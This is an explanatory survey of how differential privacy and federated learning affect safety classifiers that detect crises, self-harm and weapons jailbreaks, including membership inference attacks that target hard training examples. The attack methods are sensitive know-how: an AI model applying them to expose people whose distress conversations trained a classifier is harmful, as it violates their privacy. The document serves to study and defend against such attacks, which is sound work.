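# Privacy-preserving training and the detection of rare but severe AI harms

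## Safety classifiers, differential privacy and federated learning

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt, reply, conversation or post as harmful or safe, often by category of harm. Companies that run chatbots, social networks and health services use these classifiers to block dangerous requests, select material for human review and identify users who may be in danger. Some classifiers are trained on conversations that the participants would want kept private. Differential privacy protects these people by putting a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the trained model. Federated learning does so by training a shared model while the data stay on users' devices or inside separate institutions. This section examines whether these protections make classifiers worst at detecting the harms with the fewest examples, which are often the most severe.

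In 2022, the American telehealth company Cerebral began using a system to detect crises in the chat messages patients send to their clinicians. Replies had previously taken more than nine hours on average. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) describe the system in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*. It applies a keyword filter, followed by a logistic regression, a simple model that turns weighted features of a text into a probability. They trained it on 721 messages from 563 patients. Of these messages, 225 were labelled as crises, a category that covered thoughts of suicide or of killing someone else, domestic violence and self-injury. In October 2022, the system screened 102,471 messages, about 0.55% of them crises, and caught 97.5% of the crises. The median wait before a crisis specialist dealt with a flagged message fell to between 8 and 13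 minutes, depending on the day.

To assure patients that nobody could work out from the classifier whether their messages had helped to train it, Cerebral would have had to limit each message's influence on the classifier. The classifier could still learn to recognise a note thanking a clinician for an appointment, because hundreds of others resemble it. It might not learn to recognise a crisis that only one or two patients described in a particular way, because it would have only those few messages to learn from. Even without any privacy method, Cerebral missed four crisis messages that never reached the model because their phrasing ("tired of being alive", for instance) was not on the keyword list. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) reports experiments, mostly on images and tweets, in which private training reduced accuracy much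 more for underrepresented classes than for common ones.

### What safety classifiers do in 2026

The best-documented production classifiers guard against help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Its first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes the guarded language model's internal activity as input. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. Anthropic ran the system silently on live traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no hired attacker found one strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

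Google DeepMind did something similar for cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with hacking, and their findings shaped the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. When they set the threshold for flagging a request, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Developers commonly give false alarms more weight, though the ratio varies, because a classifier that scans all traffic has to leave nearly all of it unflagged, even if that means missing some harms.

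Other classifiers detect signs that someone may be in danger. Anthropic runs one on Claude.ai that triggers a banner with helplines when it detects possible suicidal thoughts. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a two-stage version in Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. A fast model flags anything that might concern suicide or self-injury, and a slower language model checks the flag. A confirmed risk triggers a banner and up to five turns of closer monitoring. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) built classifiers at the health company Sword Health that sort each user message into safe, self-harm or harm to others. They separate the two kinds of harm because clinicians have different duties in each case. A credible threat against someone else, or a sign that a child is being abused, can oblige a clinician to report it.

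A fourth use is reviewing stored conversations. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents an open model of the same name, from the company Reflection, that scores each request and reply in 14 categories of harm. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe items, the model catches 78.6% of harmful requests overall but 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. Its published recipe involves no privacy noise, so detection can be uneven across categories even without such noise, and any loss from privacy has to be measured against that baseline.

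These systems differ considerably in how much real user data they need. Cunningham and colleagues trained on synthetic text generated from a written set of rules. Kramár and colleagues took their attacks from cybersecurity experts and synthetic conversations, and used real traffic, with personal information removed, mainly as examples of harmless requests. The case for real data is strongest for detecting distress. Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, argue that detecting crises or delusional episodes requires authentic examples from vulnerable people. They also show that an outsider can sometimes tell which conversations a classifier was trained on. MindGuard is a partial counterexample, since its makers trained it on synthetic dialogues because high-risk moments are rare in real ones. But they tested it on conversations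 in which psychologists played the patients, so its performance on messages from actual patients is unknown.

Self-harm, delusion, abuse and emotional dependence are therefore the categories where a privacy guarantee is most likely to apply to the harmful examples themselves. These examples are also scarce. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even a specialised crisis service has few examples of the worst cases. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a crisis text service in the American West, of which only 117 had ended in an emergency referral. The researchers combined those 117 with the moderate-risk and high-risk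 conversations, partly to make the class sizes more even, and their better model still missed 38% of the combined class.

### Differential privacy

A company can delete names and telephone numbers from its training data, but the rest of the story remains, and McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, point out that a rare phrase can identify a speaker as well as a name can. Differential privacy constrains the training procedure instead, whatever the data contain. The usual definition, as Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, state it, concerns a procedure $M$ with some randomness in it. $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for any two datasets $d$ and $d'$ that differ in a single record, and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

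$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta.$$

Here $M$ is the whole training run and its output is the finished classifier. $S$ can be any property of a classifier, such as giving one particular patient's message a crisis score above 0.99. Suppose a classifier trained without that message would have this property with a probability of 1 in 10,000. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7, so including the message can raise the probability to at most 2.7 in 10,000 (plus $\delta$). At $\varepsilon = 8$ the factor is about 2,981, and the probability can rise to roughly 30%.

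The same numbers also limit what an observer can infer from the classifier. Someone who starts at even odds on whether the message was in the training data can become at most 73% sure at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.97% sure at $\varepsilon = 8$, ignoring $\delta$. Real attacks usually achieve less than these worst cases, but the formal guarantee at $\varepsilon = 8$ is weak for any single record.

The inequality compares training with the message to training without it. If the classifier learns from hundreds of other messages that a phrase in this patient's message signals danger, it will score the message highly whether or not it was trained on it. Differential privacy permits this because it restricts only what the classifier could not have learned without that one record.

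The second parameter, $\delta$, allows for a small probability that the plain $\varepsilon$ bound fails. Abadi and colleagues recommend a value below one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with $\delta$ equal to that fraction. For Cerebral's 721 messages, $\delta$ should stay below about 0.0014, and preferably far below.

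Two properties make the definition practical, and *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) states both briefly. The first is basic composition, under which privacy losses add up. An $(\varepsilon_1, \delta_1)$ computation and an $(\varepsilon_2, \delta_2)$ computation on the same data together satisfy $(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2, \delta_1 + \delta_2)$, which is why people speak of a privacy budget. A team that trains two versions of a classifier at $\varepsilon = 4$ each, and keeps the better one, has used a total of $\varepsilon = 8$ by this rule. The second property is post-processing, which means that nothing anyone does to a private output afterwards weakens the guarantee, provided they do not go back to the private data. The team can publish the classifier, compress it or move its threshold without further privacy loss. If it picks the threshold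 by checking performance on the private crisis messages, however, it has to count the privacy loss from that step too.

The privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. Under example-level privacy, $d$ and $d'$ differ in one training example, such as one message. Under user-level privacy, they differ in everything that one person contributed. At Cerebral the two are nearly the same, because the median patient in the training set had sent one message. At SafeUT the median conversation held 20 messages from the person seeking help. If each message were a separate training example with a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee for the person would weaken to $\varepsilon = 20$, which corresponds to a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

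That multiplication is the standard way to extend an example-level guarantee to a group of records. McMahan and colleagues rejected it as impractical for typed text, where one user may supply thousands of examples, and built user-level privacy into the training instead. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022) reports that Google launched the first language model trained on user data with a formal user-level guarantee. Google stated the guarantee in a related unit, and the usual conversion gives roughly $\varepsilon = 7$ for $\delta = 10^{-5}$. A user-level guarantee covers what a person wrote but not what several other users wrote about that person, a gap that matters for abuse and threats.

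### One step of DP-SGD

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples and computes a gradient, which has one number per model parameter showing how the error on those examples would change if that parameter changed. It then shifts all the parameters slightly to lower the error. Training repeats this thousands of times. DP-SGD, the private version that Abadi and colleagues introduced in its current form, alters each step as follows.

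1. Sample a batch. Include each of the $N$ records independently with probability $q = L/N$, so that the batch holds $L$ records on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example $i$ in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length $C$ by replacing $g_i$ with $g_i / \max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)$. With $C = 1$, a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. One of length 12 keeps its direction and shrinks to length 1.
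4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise to the sum, drawn for each parameter from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$.
6. Divide by $L$, multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the parameters.

Clipping guarantees that no example can move the sum by more than $C$, and the noise is large enough to mask a movement of that size. Sampling helps as well, because any given record sits out most of the steps. (Examples of rare kinds tend to produce long gradients, so clipping shortens them most.)

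A procedure called a privacy accountant adds up the loss over all the steps. Basic composition would give a uselessly large total, and much of the contribution of Abadi and colleagues was a tighter calculation, the moments accountant. For 10,000 steps with $q = 0.01$, $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, it gives $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$, where the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. Their general result is that the noise has to satisfy

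$$\sigma \ge c\,\frac{q\sqrt{T \log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

for some constant $c$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the required noise, and so does quadrupling the number of steps.

The size of the dataset enters that formula only through $q$, but it determines whether the model can still learn. With these settings, a dataset of 60,000 records yields batches of about 600, and the clipped gradients can add up to a length of 600$C$ if they all point in the same direction. The noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of 4$C$. On Cerebral's 721 messages, the same settings give the same $\varepsilon$ and the same noise, but the batches contain about seven messages, so the sum is no longer than about 7$C$. The team could sample a larger share of the messages at each step, but that would require a larger $\varepsilon$ or more noise.

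### One round of federated averaging

DP-SGD is designed for data gathered in one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed leaving the data where they are in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, and named the approach federated learning. Their algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. A central server picks a set of devices and sends them the current model. Each device trains the model on its own data for a few passes and returns an update, which is the difference between the trained model and the one it received. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to devices with more examples, and adds the average to the shared model. Because each device does more training between messages, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than sending a gradient at every step.

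Hospitals and helplines are probably more natural participants than phones in federated learning for crisis detection, because somebody has to label the messages. At Cerebral and SafeUT, trained staff judged which messages were crises.

Keeping data on the device removes one obvious danger, a central store of raw conversations, but it gives no formal privacy guarantee, because the update is computed from the data. For example, if a logistic regression uses the words in a message as features and a device holds one message, the gradient is non-zero for exactly the words in that message, so the update reveals them. Averaging over many devices obscures this information, as do cryptographic methods that let the server see only the total, but neither bounds what the final model reveals. Once the random choices of devices and batches are fixed, the same data always produce the same model, and two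 datasets that differ only in one person's data can produce models that never coincide. In that case, training does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite $\varepsilon$ with a small $\delta$.

DP-FedAvg, from a 2017 paper by McMahan and colleagues, closely resembles DP-SGD but works with a person's whole update instead of a single gradient. The server selects each user independently with probability $q$, and each selected user's device clips its update to a maximum length $S$. The server divides the weighted sum of updates by a fixed expected total, so that one person's presence cannot change the denominator, and then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to $S$. Because the clipped update contains everything a user contributed that round, the privacy guarantee holds at the user level.

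They tested it on next-word prediction with data from 763,430 users. Ordinary training reached 17.5% accuracy with 100 users per round. The private version matched that accuracy at $\varepsilon = 4.6$ and $\delta = 10^{-9}$, but it needed about 5,000 users per round and some 60 times the computation. Average accuracy held up because there were so many users to average over, an advantage that a service with 563 patients in its training set lacks. The server receives each clipped update before it adds the noise, so the guarantee protects against outsiders who obtain or query the finished model, but users still have to trust whoever runs the server.

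## What a safety classifier can reveal about the people in its training data

A safety classifier outputs only a label or a score, but its confidence can help an outsider who has a piece of text judge whether that text was in the training data. Models tend to assign higher confidence to examples they trained on than to similar examples they did not. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this technique, called membership inference, on neural networks in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*.

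Learning that someone's text was among the distress examples used to train a crisis classifier reveals more than learning that it was in a set of film reviews, because it shows that the person confided in that service and that somebody judged the conversation to be a sign of danger. The attacker must already have the text, which narrows the threat to people such as a partner or employer who has seen part of a chat. In principle the text itself can leak too, as *Deconstructing Classifiers* (Elmahdy and Salem, 2023) showed for classifiers built on language models. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) connects tests of whether a text was in the training data to European data protection law, where it matters whether someone is "reasonably likely" to be able to single a person out.

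### Attacks on safety classifiers

Hughes and colleagues were the first to systematically study membership inference against safety classifiers. They fine-tuned four open language models, three of Meta's Llama models and one of Google's Gemma models, to classify text as safe or unsafe. The text came from five public datasets: harmful and harmless prompts, multi-turn jailbreak attempts, ordinary chatbot logs, emotional-support dialogues written by crowdworkers, and transcripts of therapy sessions. Some classifiers read single prompts and others read whole conversations. A distress classifier read several conversations from the same user at once, and its unsafe examples were the support dialogues and therapy transcripts.

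Researchers attacked a classifier by comparing it with a twin trained on different data. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to a message's correct label and the twin assigns 0.5, the gap suggests that the classifier was trained on that message. When a message is easy to label, both models are nearly certain, so there is almost no gap. The researchers therefore focused on the messages that were hardest for a separate model, trained on neither dataset, to label correctly.

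The researchers measured success mainly by AUC, the chance that a random training example is rated more likely to be training data than a random outside example. Guessing gives 0.5. In all four models, the AUC was highest for the tenth of examples with the lowest confidence and fell towards 0.5 as confidence rose. For unsafe examples, concentrating on the hard cases raised the AUC by 0.08 to 0.18 when all of a model's parameters were retrained, and by 0.04 to 0.08 with LoRA, which uses less computing power by training only a small set of added parameters. The distress classifier's AUC on unsafe examples exceeded 0.75.

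Their headline figure also concerns the distress classifier. An attacker who wrongly picked out 5% of the outside conversations (a 5% false-positive rate) could identify 19% of the training conversations that the classifier had flagged as distress. They say this is 3.5 times what the best earlier methods achieve alone. That multiple is doubtful, because their own twin comparison, without any focus on hard cases, reached 18.9% for one Llama model on the same task. Dividing 19% by 3.5 gives 5.4%, about what guessing would achieve, so they may have compared against a weaker attack that uses no twin.

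How much an attacker learns from a 19% success rate depends on the share of candidate conversations that were in the training data. If half were, about 79% of the attacker's picks would be right, but if 1 in 100 were, fewer than 4% would be right.

Without the focus on hard cases, exposure varies among the four models. Each range below runs from the least exposed model to the most exposed.

| What the classifier reads | Training examples identified at a 5% false-positive rate, LoRA | Same, all parameters retrained |
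|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | 8.6–17.0% | 32.7–49.1% |
| Whole conversations | 10.9–12.7% | 1.0–12.0% |
| Several conversations per user | 6.7–18.9% | 6.7–15.4% |
| All three | 8.5–14.0% | 20.0–30.2% |

The worst figures are for short prompts, not distress. Still, 49% is a serious leak for a classifier trained on 2,000 examples, and a company might well train its first crisis detector on about that many.

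### Ambiguity and severity

When Hughes and colleagues broke down the results for single prompts by type of harm, leakage depended more on how ambiguous the category was than on how severe. If the gravest harms had leaked most, privacy protection would most affect the cases a classifier most needs to learn. Prompts on controversial topics leaked most consistently, with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.73, and hate speech reached 0.74 in one model. Financial crime, drug abuse and privacy violations were the least exposed of the 14 categories, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.69. Their explanation is that people disagree about what counts as hate speech, so the classifier has to memorise individual verdicts, whereas a request for help with fraud is easier to recognise. Self-harm and child abuse fell in between, and the comparison does not separate the effect of ambiguity from that of the number of examples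 in each category.

"Ambiguous" is also a loose description of the examples they targeted. They ranked messages by the probability that the separate model gave to the correct label, so messages it misclassified with high confidence would rank above any it rated at fifty-fifty. Some of those misclassified messages are probably contested cases, but others may be unusual or mislabelled.

The samples were also small. In a further test, on a depression classifier trained on 2,000 Reddit posts, focusing on hard cases raised the AUC from 0.61–0.65 to 0.87 and the share of posts identified from about 15% to 37.5%. But this test, like the other experiments, used only 20 hard posts per label. The comparison included about 40 posts from outside the training data, so a single false alarm would produce a false-positive rate of 2.5%.

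### Scarce examples

All these classifiers were trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, which almost no crisis service has. The best evidence on the effect of scarcity comes from image classifiers. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers fine-tuned with varying numbers of examples per class, $S$. The attacker's advantage over guessing shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{S}$, so it was about twice as large for a class with a quarter of the examples.

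The same rule follows from a simple model in which a classifier compares each new item with the average of its class. Adding one example to a class of $S$ examples moves the average by an amount proportional to $1/S$. The average also varies by chance from one training set to another, by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{S}$, and this variation hides the movement. The ratio of the movement to the variation is proportional to $1/\sqrt{S}$. An example far from the average moves it more, so a class must be larger to hide an unusual example.

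For the most exposed image in the researchers' tests, quadrupling the class size cut the attacker's advantage by only about a third. The researchers also estimated by extrapolation how large each class would have to be for an attack, at a 10% false-positive rate, to do no better than a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ permits. The estimate was 160 examples per class for the average image in a two-class task and 7 million for the most exposed image. More data can therefore protect typical patients reasonably well while leaving someone with an unusual story exposed.

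*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) found higher exposure in minority subgroups of tabular data, such as credit and court records. The paper offers a similar explanation: if a model learns about a subgroup mainly from that subgroup's own records, a record's influence on its own score is inversely proportional to the subgroup's size.

The leakage found in text is smaller. In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) tried to identify which online comments a toxicity classifier had been trained on, and compared common kinds of comment with a minority kind on which the classifier did badly. At a strict false-positive rate of 0.1%, they identified 0.44% of the training comments in the minority group and 0.10% in the least exposed group, which is no better than guessing. Two training methods designed to improve accuracy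 on the group where the classifier was least accurate did not reliably lower that group's exposure.

### Copies, paraphrases and noisy scores

A team with few crisis messages may be tempted to repeat them in the training data so that the classifier pays them more attention. Hughes and colleagues tried this and found that it exposes the hard cases further. Doubling the training data with exact copies raised the AUC on hard examples by 0.11 on average, and quadrupling it raised the AUC by 0.14, with one attack reaching 0.955. Other examples stayed between 0.50 and 0.59. (Under differential privacy, copies would also use up more of the privacy budget.)

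Paraphrases had the opposite effect from copies. When another language model reworded the messages, the AUC fell by 0.08 with twice the data and by 0.10 with four times the data, compared with no added data, and the classifier became more accurate. This is probably because the classifier sees the same idea several times but doesn't see any one wording often. An attack that tries several rewordings of a message at once might recover some of the lost signal, but the paper reports no such attack.

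Removing the exposed examples before training looks harder. A comparison of the hard examples with the rest in three kinds of embedding, which represent texts as points in space with similar texts close together, found no significant sign that the hard ones were outliers. Images may differ, since *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) reports that the most exposed pictures lie mainly at the edges of their class clusters. If the text comparison also used only 20 hard examples per label, it could easily have missed a modest difference.

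Adding random noise to the classifier's scores before anyone sees them worked better. Small amounts lowered the attack's AUC by 2 to 5 percentage points and reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. A larger amount lowered the AUC for the smallest Llama model from 0.87 to 0.70. An operator can add noise without retraining, but the model itself doesn't change, so anyone who obtains it can get scores without the noise. If the service draws fresh noise for each query, an attacker can also send the same message many times and average out the noise.

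Returning only a label, with no score, would stop the attack as tested, but not every attack. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, inferred membership from labels alone and found that defences that blur the scores made little or no difference to their method.

Informal defences have done poorly when researchers tested them on the most exposed people. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five of them on image classifiers, using attacks adapted to each defence and aimed at the most vulnerable examples. Leakage was roughly ten times what the original evaluations had suggested. Averaging leakage across people explains part of the gap, because a system that always leaked one person's data and protected everyone else's would look nearly perfect on average. DP-SGD gave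 better protection than all five defences at similar accuracy, even with too little noise for a meaningful formal guarantee.

### Unequal privacy under DP-SGD

Hughes and colleagues did not train any classifier with differential privacy, which they list as a limitation. If they had, the definition of differential privacy would have limited the share of training examples their attack could identify to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-positive rate of 5%, that limit is about 13.6%, which would have ruled out the 19% result. At $\varepsilon = 8$ and the same false-positive rate, the limit is 100%.

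People do not all get the same protection within such a ceiling. The standard calculation of $\varepsilon$ for DP-SGD treats every example as if its gradient had the maximum length $C$ at every step, although many gradients are shorter. Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used the gradient lengths from an actual training run to estimate a separate $\varepsilon$ for each example. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes of equal size, the overall guarantee was $\varepsilon = 7.8$. Individual estimates ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, and about 35% of the pictures reached the maximum.

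The pictures that the model fitted worst had the weakest privacy. Cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, had an average $\varepsilon$ of about 7.3, which is 44.2% higher than the average of about 5.1 for automobiles, the class with the highest accuracy. Because $\varepsilon$ is an exponent, the corresponding values of $e^\varepsilon$ are about 1,500 and 160. The classes are the same size, so scarcity cannot explain the gap. Cats are harder to classify, so their gradients stay large for more of the training.

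Yu and colleagues also attacked the models directly. Without differential privacy, a simple attack correctly guessed whether an example was in the training data 79.7% of the time for cats and 61.4% for ships. With differential privacy, the same attack did little better than chance on every class, although stronger attacks might still find a difference.

Every picture got at least the protection that the overall guarantee promised, but the automobiles got more than the cats. In a crisis classifier, the messages that the model handles worst would probably also have $\varepsilon$ values near the maximum. Developers usually respond to poor accuracy on a group by giving its examples more weight in training, but Yu and colleagues warn that this would widen the privacy gap.

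## Rare, severe and atypical harms, and how to measure a loss in detecting them

In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the cats that got the weakest privacy were as numerous as the automobiles but harder to classify. Harms differ in similar ways, and the phrase "rare but severe" covers several of these differences without distinguishing them. A harm can be rare in the world, meaning few conversations involve it, or rare in the training set. It can have severe consequences. Within a category, a case can be atypical, meaning it looks unlike most others, or ambiguous, meaning competent people disagree about how to label it.

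DP-SGD handles only training examples, so a harm's real-world frequency and severity don't directly affect how much a private classifier fails to learn about it, though they determine how much that failure matters. The size of the failure should depend mainly on how many examples of the harm the classifier had, how similar they were and how consistently people labelled them.

### Properties that come apart

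Suicidal conversations are a tiny share of chatbot traffic, but there are many of them. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week (Dataconomy, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, 2025). Public datasets contain few such conversations. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) pooled 24 public datasets containing roughly 97,000 prompts and found only about 1,300 on self-harm, the fewest of their seven harm categories.

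Requests for help with chemical weapons are the reverse case. They are presumably very rare in real traffic, but a developer can generate as many examples as it wants, as Anthropic did for its weapons classifiers. The test set that Ovalle and colleagues used had more harmful requests about chemical weapons (157) than in any other category, but the classifier caught only 61.1% of them, the lowest recall of the 14 categories. It caught 91.7% of harmful replies about chemical weapons, probably because a reply with a synthesis route in it is easier to tell from ordinary chemistry than a question is.

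Severe harms can also be common in the data. For *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026), a clinical psychologist reviewed 1,016 hospital notes about self-harm. Overdoses and self-poisoning accounted for 653 of them, so a hospital that trained a classifier on its own notes would have plenty of examples of a life-threatening act.

The rare methods in those notes were easy to recognise. A language model that extracted the method from each note had an F1 score (an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are) of 0.97 for hanging and 0.97 for jumping, with 14 notes each, and 1.00 for burning, with four. Its worst scores were 0.38 for "method not reported" (11 notes) and 0.40 for "other methods" (19 notes). These categories were about as rare as hanging, but their boundaries are vague, whereas a note about a hanging probably names the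 method. The model's general training no doubt included text about hanging, so the counts show how rare each method was at the hospital, not how few examples the model had learned from. A perfect score on four notes is weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true recall of about 40%.

da Cruz Filho and colleagues provide a comparison in which the training counts are known. One of their small classifiers had an F1 of 0.67 on self-harm, the scarcest category, and 0.32 on illicit acts such as fraud and drug offences, which had more examples. Much larger models were weak on illicit acts as well, and the researchers suspect the definition of the category. Scarcity still had an effect, which they had offset by giving rare categories extra weight in training. When they removed the weighting from another small classifier, its F1 on self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20.

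Atypical cases can be unambiguous. Staff at Cerebral labelled "tired of being alive" a crisis, although the keyword filter missed it. A routine insult resembles thousands of others, but people still disagree about whether it counts as hate speech. It is also much less serious than most crises. Some of the most serious cases are atypical because no single message looks alarming. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes signs of risk that are subtle, spread over several messages or mixed into ordinary conversation.

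The ambiguity of a case can also depend on what people have to label. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), a detection system and human annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained a risk, but less well on which turn it first appeared in. OpenAI reports that clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies to people in distress agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time.

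Disagreement of this kind can outweigh the effect of privacy. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) reports results for one mental-health safety system under two sets of clinicians' labels. Clinicians labelled 18 of 94 messages as crises in the main set and 26 in the alternative set. One check's miss rate was 2 in 13 (15.4%) under the main labels and 1 in 18 (5.6%) under the alternative ones, even though the system was the same. A team that switched labellers when it trained a private version could have mistaken that difference for a gain or loss caused by privacy.

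### Categories with almost no examples

The Civil Comments dataset, a standard source for training toxicity classifiers, has more than 1.8 million training comments. A comment's score for each category is the share of its annotators who applied that label. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) examined a classifier trained on this dataset but left out the "severe toxicity" category because only eight comments scored above 0.5 on it. A comment scores above 0.5 only if more than half of its annotators call it severe, so disagreement among annotators may explain some of the scarcity.

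Developers often merge categories that have little data. da Cruz Filho and colleagues reduced the 12 hazards in a public standard to seven categories, partly because some hazards, such as child sexual abuse and indiscriminate weapons, had too little data for a separate category. They put child sexual abuse in a general category for sexual content, and grouped chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with violent crime under "physical harm". Merging is a sensible way to train a usable classifier, but it hides losses in detecting the individual hazards. Under private training, the classifier could stop recognising child sexual abuse while its recall on sexual content held steady, and the published scores would not show the loss.

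A classifier can also learn less from a dataset than the number of examples suggests. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used a language model to check two popular safety datasets with 43,452 and 49,388 pairs of responses. In one, 82.2% of the "chosen" responses were unsafe, because annotators had only picked the safer of two. In the other, 87.2% of the "rejected" responses were safe, because annotators had rejected them as unhelpful. A classifier trained to treat "chosen" as safe and "rejected" as unsafe would therefore learn from many wrong labels.

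### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

A service has to limit false alarms, because either someone has to review them or users see unwanted banners. The fair way to compare a private classifier with an ordinary one is therefore to set both to flag the same share of harmless conversations, then compare the share of harmful conversations each one catches in each category.

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful. That is one in 10,000, the share of ChatGPT messages that OpenAI estimates show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose also that classifiers trained with and without privacy protections both flag 0.1% of the harmless conversations, and that private training lowers recall from 90% to 70%.

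| | Ordinary classifier | Private classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.899% | 99.897% |

The number of misses triples, but accuracy falls by only 0.002 percentage points. A program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate, which is higher than either classifier. *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (Xu and Cormode, 2025) gives this as a reason not to rely on accuracy when one class is much larger than the other.

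AUC, which here compares harmful examples with harmless ones, has a different but related flaw. It equals the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, but a service that can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 0.1% operates in the first thousandth of that range. A classifier could lose all its recall there and its AUC would fall by at most 0.001.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common the harm is, so a figure from a balanced test is a poor guide to precision on live traffic. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) tests a crisis filter from the health company Verily on 1,800 messages, about 7% of which concerned suicide. The filter caught 94.4% of these and wrongly flagged 1.0% of the rest, so 87.5% of its suicide flags were correct. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. At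 that frequency, with the same two rates, about 4.5% of the filter's suicide flags would be correct. To improve precision, a team would have to raise the threshold, so it would need to know the filter's recall at a false-positive rate much lower than 1%.

A single figure for the total loss has to weight categories by the harm that follows from a miss. If category $k$ has $n_k$ harmful cases, and recall falls from $R_k$ to $R'_k$ at the same false-positive rate, the added harm is

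$$\sum_k w_k\, n_k\, (R_k - R'_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the average harm of one missed case. Suppose privacy costs one percentage point of recall on 10,000 cases of harassment and 20 points on 100 cases of suicidal planning. That makes 100 extra misses in one category and 20 in the other. The losses are equal if a missed suicidal plan is five times as bad as missed harassment. At fifty times as bad, the suicide loss is ten times larger. No dataset can supply these weights, so a developer that publishes only a weighted total has built its own moral judgement into the result. Publishing recall for each category lets readers apply their own.

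### Shifted thresholds and lost ranking

A private classifier may catch fewer crises only because all its scores have dropped. Suppose an ordinary classifier scores most crisis messages near 0.9 and most harmless ones near 0.3, while a private version scores them near 0.4 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the private version misses most crises, but the operator can lower the threshold to 0.25 and catch them again without retraining. If the private version also scored most crisis messages near 0.1, any threshold low enough to catch them would flag most harmless messages too. Changing the threshold could not fix this, because the classifier would no longer rank crisis messages above harmless ones.

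OpenAI appears to have found the milder problem in its own products. According to its *Helping people when they need it most*, harmful content usually got past the company's blocks because a classifier underestimated its severity, and the company was adjusting its thresholds. A lower threshold works if the missed content still scored above nearly all harmless content. Otherwise, it would mostly add false alarms.

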